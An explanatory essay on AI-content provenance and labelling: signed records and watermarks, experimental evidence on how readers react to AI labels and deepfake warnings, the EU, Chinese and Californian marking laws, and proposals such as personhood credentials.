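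Indicator's audits tested whether platforms labelled AI content. They do not show how often platforms keep, or at least display, the history of a signed photograph, which someone posting a picture of a real flood would need. A platform can label a synthetic picture correctly and still delete the record, as LinkedIn does.

### An honest file with no record

Most genuine photographs have no record. The photographer may own an older camera, or a website may have stripped the record. C2PA's advice on these files is inconsistent. Its explainer answers "Maybe" when asked whether to distrust them, and adds that people should not judge a file purely by whether it has a record, but its deployment guidance tells readers to treat files with missing records cautiously. IPTC hopes that a missing record will eventually be enough to suggest that content may be untrustworthy.

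How much a missing record should count depends on how many genuine pictures have one. If forgers remove all records from their fakes, the chance that a picture with no record is fake is

b ÷ [b + (1 − b)(1 − a)]

where b is the share of all pictures that are fake and a is the share of genuine ones that have a record. Suppose half of the pictures an editor receives are fake. If only 0.54% of the genuine ones have a record, as in IPTC's count, finding no record raises the chance of a fake from 50% to 50.1%. The editor has learned almost nothing.

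Suppose that 90% of genuine pictures had records and no fakes did. If half of all pictures were fake, a picture without a record would have a 91% chance of being fake. But if only one picture in ten were fake, 47% of the pictures without records would still be genuine. Even with wide adoption, a missing record would be a reason to look for other evidence rather than to reject the picture.

### Anonymous sources and witnesses

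A record that helps a newspaper verify a photograph could also help the police find the person who took it. The location and exact time in the record may be enough to identify a witness to police violence, even without a name. World Privacy Forum quotes an election specialist who tested the standard and warned that its wider use would increase "the threat of persecution through metadata". C2PA's own study of possible harms considers a government that issues digital certificates to all its citizens. If the law required journalists to attach their identities to what they posted, officials could use the records to persecute them.

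C2PA replies that signing is voluntary and that a record doesn't have to name anyone. In January 2024 it removed statements about people's identities from the core standard. A separate group now maintains an optional extension for people and organisations that want to add their names. But product makers decide what their cameras and programs record by default, and the World Privacy Forum points out that C2PA can't force them to follow its privacy advice.

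If a phone signs every picture with the same key, leaving out the photographer's name may not keep them anonymous. Someone could match an anonymous protest photograph to a holiday picture that the phone's owner had posted publicly. Lynch and Hanna explain that the Pixel 10 avoids this by using a new key and certificate for each photograph. Google's certificate authority checks that the request comes from a genuine phone, without asking for the user's account or keeping an internet address. This prevents anyone from linking the pictures through their certificates, though a familiar street or face could still reveal who took them.

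The standard also lets people delete sensitive statements, such as the location, without changing the picture. In one of C2PA's examples, a human rights organisation removes information about the person who filmed police violence before releasing the footage. The record still shows that a deletion took place, and the standard forbids deleting the list of edits. IPTC says that many tools do not yet handle deletions properly.

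For now, IPTC advises news publishers to strip all existing records before publication and add a new one with only the information they are willing to stand behind. A witness could send a signed original privately to a newspaper, which would check it and publish the picture under its own signature. Readers could then no longer trace the picture back to the camera and would have to trust the newspaper's checks. "You can't have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity," says Paul Reinitz, a consultant whom IPTC quotes.

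This arrangement protects only witnesses who can find an organisation they trust that is willing to take the risk. Someone who posts footage directly must either publish details that could identify them or remove the record, which would give viewers less reason to believe the footage. A witness with an older phone doesn't have that choice, because the phone can't sign footage.

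## How readers respond to labels

Most readers never inspect a watermark or a signed record. At best they see a short label beside a post, such as "AI-generated". Such a label can tell them how the content was made or warn them that it may mislead.

These purposes can conflict. Suppose a council officer asks a chatbot to write up the results of a local water test, checks the figures and publishes the report. An AI label would be accurate, but the report is true and needs no warning. If somebody posts a real photograph of a flood abroad and claims it shows the local high street, the post needs a warning, but an AI label would be wrong. A reader who takes "AI-generated" to mean false and no label to mean true will misjudge both.

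### Belief in false posts

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, tested both kinds of label on 7,579 Americans in two experiments in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some saw the post without a label, and the rest saw it with one of several.

In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations. That would move a typical viewer from the 50th to about the 44th percentile of the unlabelled group. A "Manipulated" label reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations and a "False" label by 0.23, although the gap between "False" and "AI-generated" could be due to chance. In the second experiment, a label that mentioned AI and warned that the image could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

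The plain AI label had no measurable effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post, while the other three labels in the first experiment made people less willing to share it. But people found the AI label more helpful than the "False" label for understanding how the image was made. Whether the AI label worked therefore depends on whether it was meant to inform people or to stop fakes from spreading.

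Wording made less difference in Germany. In April 2025, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (*Implied Authenticity Effect?*) showed 877 Instagram users twelve posts each and asked whether the pictured events had really happened. An "AI-generated" label reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations and a "Misleading" label by 0.28. The smaller print under "Misleading" also mentioned AI, so the study did not cleanly compare the two messages.

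*Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) found that people considered more detailed labels more transparent, but the added detail did not change how they engaged with the images.

### Belief in true posts

Every post in the American experiments was false, so a label that made people doubt everything would have looked like a success. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) separated doubt about false claims from general doubt by asking 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge 24 posts, with equal numbers of true and false claims and of real and AI images. One group saw no labels, a second saw labels on all the AI images, and a third saw some labels on the wrong images.

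People correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% of the time when it did not. But the labels also made people less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

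People seem to have used the label as a shortcut to judge the claim, which is the risk illustrated by the water report and flood photograph. They did so even when a third of the labels were wrong. The true posts with AI images were somewhat artificial, because the researchers had made them by rewriting the captions of false ones, but other research has found a similar effect. In two experiments with 11,044 people, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labels on AI images reduced belief in political news posts, and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true.

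The evidence is mixed. *It Works When It Works* reports that labels on political images changed whether people thought a human had made the images, but not whether they thought the images were true.

Written arguments may be less sensitive to labels. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. According to PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, the messages shifted people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the label made no significant difference. This is disappointing for anyone who hoped that labels would protect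 voters from machine-written propaganda, though readers can still judge an argument on its merits, which don't depend on whether a machine wrote it.

### After a deepfake warning

A video of a confession is evidence of guilt only if the person really made the confession, so viewers who know the video is fake should ignore it. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether they do.

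In the first two of the three experiments, Americans watched a video of a fictional local official admitting to taking a bribe. In the third, British participants watched a video of a fictional vegan influencer admitting to eating meat. Some people first read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read that the video itself was a deepfake. The table shows the share of viewers in the second and third experiments who thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

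| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake bribery confession | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real bribery confession | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Fake meat-eating confession | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Real meat-eating confession | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

The specific warning helped a lot, but about half of the people who received it still relied on the fake. When noise from a slot machine hid the official's confession, only 10.4% thought he was guilty because of the video. Half of the people who accepted that the meat-eating video was fake still used it to conclude that the influencer was guilty.

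Each condition in the table had only 34 to 60 participants. The story was also fictional, and some participants may have treated the confession as part of the plot, as filmgoers accept that a character is a murderer. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

A larger study found the same pattern. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two experiments, each with 1,250 British participants. In a deepfake video, a supposed witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning that the video was probably fake reduced belief that the politician was guilty, but viewers who were warned were still more suspicious of him than people who had only read about the crash. In the second experiment, a voiceover told some viewers that the witness had fraud convictions. The voiceover and the warning together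 removed only about half of the effect the video had on unwarned viewers who were told the witness was a respected doctor.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike unexplained events. If the politician was not driving, nobody knows who was, so viewers hold on to the only answer they have. A correction that named the real driver might therefore work better than a warning alone, but the experiments did not test this.

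Falsely telling people that the real video of a bribery confession was a deepfake cut the share who relied on it from 89.7% to 65.8%, so a mistaken label could give a guilty person the liar's dividend.

### Posts without a label

Labels can also change what people think of unlabeled posts. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 5,271 Americans 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings. Another saw half of the false headlines marked as disputed by fact-checkers. The second group believed the marked headlines a little less than the first group did, but believed the unmarked ones a little more, as if somebody had checked and approved them.

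This inference is partly reasonable. If warnings appear only on false headlines, the chance that a headline without one is true is

p ÷ [p + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

where p is the share of all headlines that are true and c is the share of false ones that carry a warning. Suppose half of all headlines are true. If fact-checkers catch 20% of the false ones, a headline without a warning has a 56% chance of being true, slightly better than before. But a reader who thinks they catch 90% will put the chance at 91%. The danger comes mainly from overestimating how much the fact-checkers have covered.

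In a second experiment, with 1,568 people, Pennycook and colleagues used a bolder "FALSE" stamp and asked which stories people would consider sharing. Engineers Ireland's *The catch to putting warning labels on fake news* reports that, without any stamps, people would consider sharing 29.8% of false stories. When some stories were stamped, the figure fell to 16.1% for stamped false stories but rose to 36.2% for unstamped ones. On these figures, warnings reduce the overall sharing of false stories only if they cover at least 32% of them, assuming the rise for unstamped stories is the same at every level of coverage. That rise would probably be smaller if warnings were rare.

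Later research has mostly found a similar but smaller effect for AI labels on images. In the German experiment, the groups that saw labels saw them on only half of the AI images. Seeing labels increased belief in unlabelled images by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much as it reduced belief in labelled ones. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made other images seem more authentic. But *It Works When It Works* found an overall effect close to zero, because labels also made some people more suspicious of everything they saw afterwards.

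A calculation like the one for false stories suggests that AI labels in the German experiment would reduce overall belief in AI images if they covered more than about 17% of those images. The threshold falls to 11% if the calculation counts only the rise in belief for unlabelled AI images, but that rise was too small to distinguish from chance. Instagram labelled 14% of the AI images in Indicator's 2026 test, so its labels may have done very little good on balance.

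The rise in belief was clearer for real photographs. That is welcome if the captions are honest, but harmful when somebody uses a real flood picture to support a false story. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels made people more likely to believe this sort of post, even though every unlabelled picture in one of their groups was a real photograph. Complete and accurate AI labelling would therefore not solve the problem.

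Explaining the system to readers may not solve the problem either. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that the effect persists after people learn how the labelling policy works. Pennycook and colleagues eliminated the effect by adding "TRUE" stamps to some of the true headlines, which made it clear that nobody had checked the others. YouTube's "Captured with a camera" notice resembles those stamps, but it confirms only where the footage came from, so it could make matters worse when a real video has a false caption.

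### The penalty for honest disclosure

People who admit to using AI may lose trust even when their work is good. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues that used Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by people. Readers trusted a profile less if they thought AI had written it, but only when they believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles, which is what online marketplaces now contain.

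Readers may also assume that AI did more than it did. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite work by Altay and Gilardi, who found that an AI label reduced trust in news headlines, even true ones, because people thought AI had written the whole text. A reporter who used AI only to fix grammar would lose as much trust as one who used it to write the story. Meta ran into this problem when it put "Made with AI" on pictures that their makers considered genuine. After complaints, it changed the label to "AI info".

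The penalty for disclosing AI use gives honest people a reason to hide it. Suppose disclosure costs a freelance designer an average of $10 of business per job, and getting caught hiding AI use would cost $200. The designer would make more money on average by hiding it if the chance of getting caught were below 5%. Since detectors miss a lot and clients rarely check, many designers could expect to get away with it. The label would then mostly identify designers honest enough to disclose, and customers would avoid them in favour of competitors who used AI just as much but hid it.

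*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) notes that the reliability of self-declared labels depends on social enforcement. A liar can easily leave a label off, so labeling is not a costly signal. The paper also notes that researchers have studied viewers' reactions more than creators' disclosures, so it is unclear how many creators leave labels off to avoid a bad reaction. Readers would penalize labeled work less if the label described what the AI did, such as "translated with AI", and if they understood and believed the distinction.

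### Whether people notice

A label has no effect on readers who don't notice it. Some participants in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments said they had at first missed the small banner under the image, although they were looking at only one post. Many participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' discussion groups had never noticed AI labels on platforms that already used them. Labels therefore probably have smaller effects on real platforms than in experiments, especially when people spend only a few seconds on each post. In *Human or AI?*, a Canadian evaluation of labels on social media, Lockhart and Tessono (2025) concluded that the platforms' current approach was not working.

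Signed records require even more of readers, who have to notice a small pin, click on it and understand a history of edits. The labelling experiments showed people the message directly, so they do not measure how many would make that effort. Those who do may still misread the record. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, an earlier study of displays similar to Content Credentials found that people confused the credibility of the record with the credibility of the picture.

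Nevertheless, about 76% of the participants who saw labels in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey wanted them on real platforms. This may be partly because they want to know how a picture was made, which a label can show even if it does not help anyone spot a false claim.

### Platforms, journalists and courts

Defenders of labelling can reply that platforms can act on a watermark or a signed record even if nobody notices a label. Wittenberg and colleagues suggest combining labels with other measures, such as removing misleading posts, showing them to fewer people or penalising the accounts responsible. But a platform that applied these measures to everything made with AI would suppress the council's water report and leave the false flood post alone, so somebody would still need to judge whether a post was misleading. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers push for AI labels* similarly argues that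 labels should reflect whether a change matters to the audience, not just describe it in technical terms.

Journalists can use an AI label as a reason to investigate. One picture in the German experiment showed the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. Fact-checkers at the news agency DPA identified it as fake partly because the tattoo on his face was the wrong shape and one on his chest was missing. A reliable label would have saved them some of that work. Unlike a reader scrolling through a feed, they would also have known not to assume that a picture without a label was genuine.

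A court has even more time, so it can question the person who made a recording and hear from an expert who has examined the file. A signed record would give both sides something specific to test, such as the time of signing or a gap in the editing history, but only if it is still attached to the file or somebody has kept a copy. Without that record, a judge would learn very little from the words "AI-generated" on a web page.

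## Laws that require synthetic content to be marked

A designer who admits to using AI may lose work to one who hides it, so voluntary labels can favour the dishonest. One answer is to make marking compulsory, as laws in the European Union, China and California do. The EU's law applies to AI companies and organisations that publish synthetic content. China's also applies to platforms, and California's extends in stages to platforms and makers of cameras and phones.

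### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its transparency rules, in Article 50, distinguish the companies that supply AI systems ("providers") from the businesses and public bodies that use them ("deployers"). For example, OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and an advertising agency that uses it to make a poster is a deployer.

Providers must put a detectable, machine-readable mark on the audio, images, video and text that their systems generate or alter, even when the content could not mislead anyone. Providers of chatbots must also make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. This is much milder than the ban on "counterfeit people" that Dennett wanted.

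Deployers must tell people directly about deepfakes and about AI-made or altered text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. Deepfakes are AI-made or altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic picture of an invented flood could count. People must be able to see or hear the notice without special tools when they first encounter the content, so a hidden watermark is not enough.

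### What the rules leave out

Providers do not have to mark the output of tools that only help with standard editing, or that do not substantially change the user's material or its meaning. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives spelling and grammar correction as examples. Computer code and intermediate materials in film production are also exempt.

Public-interest text needs no visible label if either a person has reviewed it or an editor has controlled it, and someone is legally responsible for publishing it. The European Commission expects the reviewer to know the subject and examine the substance, so a spelling check does not count. The council's water report would need no label if the officer checked it properly and the council took responsibility. A news site would have to label machine-written articles that no editor had read.

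This rule is better targeted than a general AI label because it depends on whether anybody checked the text. But it may be hard to enforce, because publishers do not have to document each review. An authority might struggle to prove that an editor approved an article without reading it.

Deepfakes have no such editorial exemption. If they are part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer can disclose them in a way that does not spoil the work, such as in the credits. Uses that the law authorises for fighting crime are exempt.

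A private person who makes a deepfake for fun and posts it on social media is not a deployer and does not have to label it, but someone who regularly earns money this way is a deployer. Platforms that only pass on other people's content are not deployers either, although the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) strongly encourage them to preserve the marks. A deepfake of a flood that a private person posts for fun could therefore reach thousands of people without a visible label and without anyone breaking Article 50, as long as the AI company had added its hidden mark. These rules do not cover a real flood photograph with a false caption.

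### Dates and fines

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU had published an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which gave providers until 2 December to start marking the output of systems already on the market before August. Providers of newer systems had to comply immediately, and deployers got no extra time. Ball (2026) points out in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that most of the chatbots and image generators people used that summer were in the older group. Nobody has to label content from before 2 August.

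The maximum fine for missing marks is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000. A separate ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent began on 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. Some Chinese news reports wrongly gave the 7% figure for missing marks.

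National authorities do most of the enforcement. The European Commission's AI Office supervises systems, such as ChatGPT, whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into the largest platforms and search engines.

### The Code of Practice

Article 50 leaves the marking method open, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, specifies one. Six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they have to obey Article 50 either way.

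Providers that sign the Code agree to mark image, audio, video and document files with both a digitally signed, time-stamped record in the file and an imperceptible watermark in the content. The Code does not name a standard for the record, but IPTC says that C2PA's is the only technology that fits. Text that people copy and paste cannot carry a record, so it needs only the watermark, and very short text needs neither.

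Providers may also keep fingerprints of their images or logs of their text to compare with suspicious material, though they cannot rely on these methods alone. A log could identify a passage even without a watermark, but the company would have to store what its customers generated. The Code therefore gives users control over what the company logs and how long it keeps the data.

Each provider must offer a free detection tool and open it to the public if the public may see the content. For plain text, however, providers may limit access to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, until detection becomes more reliable. This is why OpenAI and Anthropic can keep their text detectors off the public web. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use.

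The Code supplies deployers with a common icon showing the capital letters "AI". One version adds "generated" and another "modified", because people in user tests found icons with these words clearer. Deployers can design their own icon if it meets the same requirements. Viewers must be able to notice the icon without clicking, and audio deepfakes need a spoken notice or another recognisable sound. The drafters state that the label indicates artificial origin, not trustworthiness, but many people in the labelling experiments treated it as a guide to both.

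### No single technique is good enough

The Act requires marking methods to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible. In the Code, effective means that people can get and understand the result of a check, and reliable means that the check is accurate. A robust mark survives changes such as cropping, and an interoperable one works across different companies' systems. The drafters acknowledge that in most cases "no single marking technique suffices" to meet all four requirements.

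The laws call for two marks because a signed record is easier to check and a watermark is harder to lose by accident. Plain text has only the watermark, so it lacks the protection of a second mark.

Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to adopt at least one shared arrangement that makes the detectors easier to use together. They could agree on a standard way to send a file to the right detector, add a public signpost to the content identifying its detector, or build a joint tool. IPTC notes that until then, a person checking for watermarks has to try each company's system in turn.

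The Code is vaguer about accuracy. It asks providers to demonstrate "low error rates", but its reliability requirements set no maximum. Authorities will need to set one, because a small change in the false-positive rate can greatly affect how many flags are wrong.

### Who signed

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, according to the list kept by the European Commission (2026). Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, so 56 signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and the image company Black Forest Labs. The deployers include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and several Greek and Lithuanian news sites.

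The list did not include Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Midjourney, xAI, or the Chinese companies ByteDance and DeepSeek. Companies missing from the list may still mark their content. Adobe, for example, adds Content Credentials to its AI images and helps run C2PA.

Signing the Code of Practice mainly makes it easier for companies to show compliance. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the Code adequate for that purpose. *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (European Commission, 2026) warns that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information and may have to compare their own methods with the Code's.

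### China and California

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. AI services must add a hidden label to each file they generate, with the service's name or code and a reference number for the content. They must also add visible or audible labels to content that could confuse the public, such as chatbot text, cloned voices and realistic scenes. A user can ask for a copy without the visible or audible label but must accept responsibility for labelling it. The service must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

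Chinese platforms must check uploaded content for these labels. If a platform finds a hidden label, it must tell viewers that the content is synthetic. If it finds no hidden label but the uploader says AI made the content, it must tell viewers that the content may be synthetic. If it finds only other traces of AI, it must tell them that the content is suspected to be synthetic. These three notices reflect uncertainty more accurately than a single "AI" label, although viewers may not notice the difference. The measures also require users to declare synthetic content when they publish it, and forbid anyone to maliciously remove or forge labels.

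These rules were already in force when the customer sent synthetic videos of dead crabs, but the seller still had to spot the fakes by eye.

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, and an October 2025 amendment moved the start date for AI companies from January to 2 August 2026. The Act covers AI systems with more than a million monthly users and applies to images, video and audio but not text. Companies must embed a hidden disclosure, let users add a visible one, and provide a free detector.

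The amendment also set later dates for other businesses. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must show users whether a file has a provenance record in a widely adopted format, and must not knowingly strip that record if they can technically avoid it. Cameras, phones and other recording devices must by default embed hidden records in the files they capture, if the model is first produced for sale in California from 2028. Of the three laws, only California's does much for genuine photographs. It could greatly increase the number that carry provenance records and stop platforms from deleting those records, which most platforms now do.

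| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force for AI companies | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for marking by older systems | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Covers text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Platforms | Encouraged to keep marks | Must look for labels and notify viewers | Must keep and show records from 2027 |
| Cameras and phones | No duty | No duty | New models from 2028 |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Depends on other Chinese laws | $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately |

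### Enforcement so far

The EU's rules are too new to have much of an enforcement record, since the grace period ended only on 2 December. 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Poland's AI office, the first national body of its kind in the EU, opened on 28 October. The office can inspect companies, order them to correct problems or stop using a system, and impose fines. The report also notes that the EU's common technical standards for marking are unfinished, which could make it harder to penalise a company for choosing the wrong method.

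### Marks that people cannot read

Ball calls the EU's approach "Machine-Only Transparency". A company can comply fully with the marking rule, yet a person who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. The Commission responds that deployers must label deepfakes visibly and that providers must offer free detectors. These requirements help with professional content, but private senders don't have to add a label, and recipients must already be suspicious to look for a detector.

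Platforms could solve much of this problem by reading the marks automatically and displaying a notice. The AI Act does not require them to, and Indicator's tests showed how often they fail to do so voluntarily. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) says it is unclear whether the AI company or the platform would be liable if someone strips the mark from a deepfake and spreads it. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks, but it is also unclear whether offering users the AI icon would be enough to comply.

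### Open-weight models and foreign providers

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a watermark. The AI Act's general exemption for open-source software does not extend to Article 50, but that article applies only to finished systems, not to the models inside them. The first draft of the Code would have required model makers that signed it to build in marks. According to Slaughter and May, the final version only encourages them to do so, which matches the Act. Developers of open-source systems need only advise users in the documentation not to remove signed records.

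The drafters answer that any company that builds a product on an open model becomes a provider and has to mark the output. That should work for ordinary businesses, but not for a fraudster running the model at home. From 2027, California's amendment bars websites that offer AI systems for download from knowingly hosting any that lack the required disclosures. This could make unmarked systems harder to find, though people could still share copies they already have.

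The European Commission applies the EU's rules to any provider, foreign or European, that puts a system on the EU market. It also applies them to providers elsewhere if people use the output in the EU, unless that use is incidental or unforeseeable. This gives large foreign companies with European customers good reason to comply, but much less to small anonymous websites with no assets in Europe.

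### Burdens on lawful speech

Some critics argued that watermarks would make AI writing worse by influencing word choice. Kalina Bontcheva, who helped lead the drafting of the Code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, which is why the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The Watermarking Era*). Google's large test of watermarked Gemini answers supports her.

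Visible labels are a more serious burden. Uuk also reports that Walter Pasquarelli, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks people engage much less with media once they know AI made it. A charity that used a labelled reconstruction to illustrate a true report could lose readers even though it had deceived no one. The EU argues that people have a right to know when content is artificial, and that the exemptions for edited text and the lighter rule for art and satire protect most legitimate work.

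A Californian case shows why the lighter rule matters. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a separate state law that banned deceptive election deepfakes and allowed parodies only if they were labelled. One plaintiff had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, and the required label would have filled his whole screen. Under the EU's Code, he could put the notice in the video's description. But this option exists only for "evidently" satirical work, so a parody realistic enough to fool people might still need the full label.

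## What replacing unreliable signals would require

Marking laws set rules for new synthetic files, but they don't settle what people should do about unmarked files, old files, or the letters and photographs they used to trust on sight. Anyone who wants to replace an unreliable signal has to do much the same as the English government did when it had a similar problem with its silver in 1696. The government set a standard for good coin, tried to issue enough of it, withdrew the old coin, fixed dates after which old coin was worth less, decided who would bear the loss, and punished people who cheated.

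### The recoinage tasks applied to content

Parliament could define a good shilling by its weight and purity. The C2PA standard similarly sets requirements for records of a file's origin. No single standard of accuracy would suit everyone, but each institution can decide what it will accept. For example, a shop could stop accepting uploaded pictures of damaged goods and ask for live video through its own app, which is harder to fake.

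Issuing enough of the new signal takes longer. In 1695 the better coin already existed, but Lowndes found it made up no more than 0.5% of large payments to the Exchequer. In its November count, IPTC found Content Credentials on almost the same share of news photographs, 0.54%. From 2028, California will require new cameras and phones to add records. Even if every new phone in the world complied and people replaced their phones every four years, by 2030 only half of them would have a phone that adds these records. In the meantime, people still have to hire workers and report the news. Lowndes saw the same difficulty with silver, and in his report, on the Newton and the Mint site, he considered how to go on "Supplying Currant Coins for the Commerce" while the Mint did its work.

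Nobody can withdraw every unsigned photograph from circulation, and trying would be a mistake because most are genuine. An archive can instead sign its old photographs now, much like the rule that let people keep using whole hammered coins if they punched a hole through the middle. The signature would expose later changes but, like the hole, it wouldn't prove that the item was sound to begin with.

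No authority can set one cut-off date for all content, but an institution can set one for what it receives. A newspaper might announce that from 2030 it will ask for extra evidence with any new photograph that has no signed record. This would be fairer than refusing unsigned pictures outright. Tax collectors did something similar after May 1696, when they kept accepting clipped silver but at a reduced price. But deadlines create opportunities for fraud. Before the 1696 deadline, people could clip a coin once more and still hand it in at face value. If the newspaper exempts photographs taken before 2030, forgers will claim their new fakes are old pictures.

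Replacing an unreliable signal also requires deciding who pays. Doubt about who would bear the loss on clipped coin helped cause the panic that Kleer describes. People could similarly lose confidence in genuine photographs if institutions say they will distrust unsigned ones but offer the owners no help. For content, someone must pay for cameras, certificates and staff time, and honest people are harmed when nobody believes them. If nobody decides how to share these burdens, they will fall mostly on people with the weakest evidence. It would be fairer for the institution that demands the new signal to pay for it.

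Enforcement is possible only in some settings. A certificate authority can revoke a dishonest signer's certificate, and a court can punish a witness who lies about a video, but nobody can stop friends from forwarding fakes to each other. Replacing an unreliable signal is therefore most realistic where the recipient has a reason to check the content and can refuse it.

### What an unmarked file tells you

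Suppose half of all files are synthetic, and 60% of those carry a mark that survives until somebody checks. Out of 1,000 files, 500 are synthetic and 300 of these have a mark. That leaves 700 unmarked files, of which 200, or about 29%, are synthetic. If 95% of synthetic files kept their marks, only 25 of the 525 unmarked files would be synthetic, or about 5%. In general, the synthetic share of unmarked files is

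s(1 − m) ÷ [s(1 − m) + (1 − s)]

where s is the share of all files that are synthetic and m is the share of synthetic files with a surviving mark.

Signing genuine files has the opposite effect, since an unsigned file becomes more suspicious as signing becomes more common. The table assumes that half of all files are synthetic and that no file carries the wrong kind of mark.

| Share of that kind of file that carries a mark | Unmarked files that are synthetic, if only synthetic files are marked | Unmarked files that are synthetic, if only genuine files are signed |
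|---|---|---|
| 0.54% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| 60% | 29% | 71% |
| 95% | 5% | 95% |

The first row uses IPTC's figure for signed news photographs. Either method needs wide coverage before an unmarked file means much.

If 60% of synthetic files are marked and 60% of genuine files are signed, half of the files with neither a mark nor a signature are still synthetic, just as before. But only 400 of the 1,000 files are in that group, so people have fewer doubtful ones to investigate. At 95% coverage there would be 50.

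These averages can be misleading when somebody has a reason to remove the mark. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 photographs of damaged goods, half of them synthetic, and the senders have removed the marks from 80% of the fakes. Then 400 of the 900 unmarked photographs, or 44%, are fake, even if nearly all synthetic pictures elsewhere on the internet still have their marks. Honest customers have good reason to keep a signature. Marking synthetic files is therefore more useful for everyday content, which a few big companies generate, and signing genuine files is more useful when the sender wants to prove something.

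Both kinds of mark can also mislead. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), warns of "reversal" attacks that make genuine files look synthetic or synthetic files look genuine. Someone could, for example, use an AI tool to change a small patch of sky in a real photograph of a crime, then point to the resulting AI mark as evidence that the whole picture is fake. The researchers recommend showing people which part of a picture has changed.

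They also suggest that public checking tools show only results that meet a high standard of confidence. The most reliable method they found combines a record signed in a secure online system with a watermark that can be used to recover the record if somebody strips it out. An ordinary camera with no internet connection cannot reach that standard, because its owner can tamper with it. Camera makers would need to build in a protected component to do the signing.

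### Proof that an account belongs to a person

Marks on files don't stop one person from pretending to be a thousand people. In 2017, the US communications regulator asked for opinions on internet rules and received millions of fake comments. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way for people to prove online that they are real without revealing who they are.

An issuer, such as a tax office, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials, then gives them one to keep on their phone. When the person joins a website, the phone proves mathematically that it holds a valid credential, without revealing which one. It also creates a pseudonym that stays the same on that site but differs on every other site, so the site can refuse a second account or keep out somebody it has banned. Neither the site nor the issuer can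 track the person across sites, even if they work together.

The proposal relied on the fact that AI in 2024 could neither turn up in person nor break advanced cryptography. Its strength is that it limits the volume of posts without requiring anyone to judge their content. A campaign that wanted to post 1,000 comments would need 1,000 credentials. It could still pay people to lend theirs, but that would cost more than opening free accounts.

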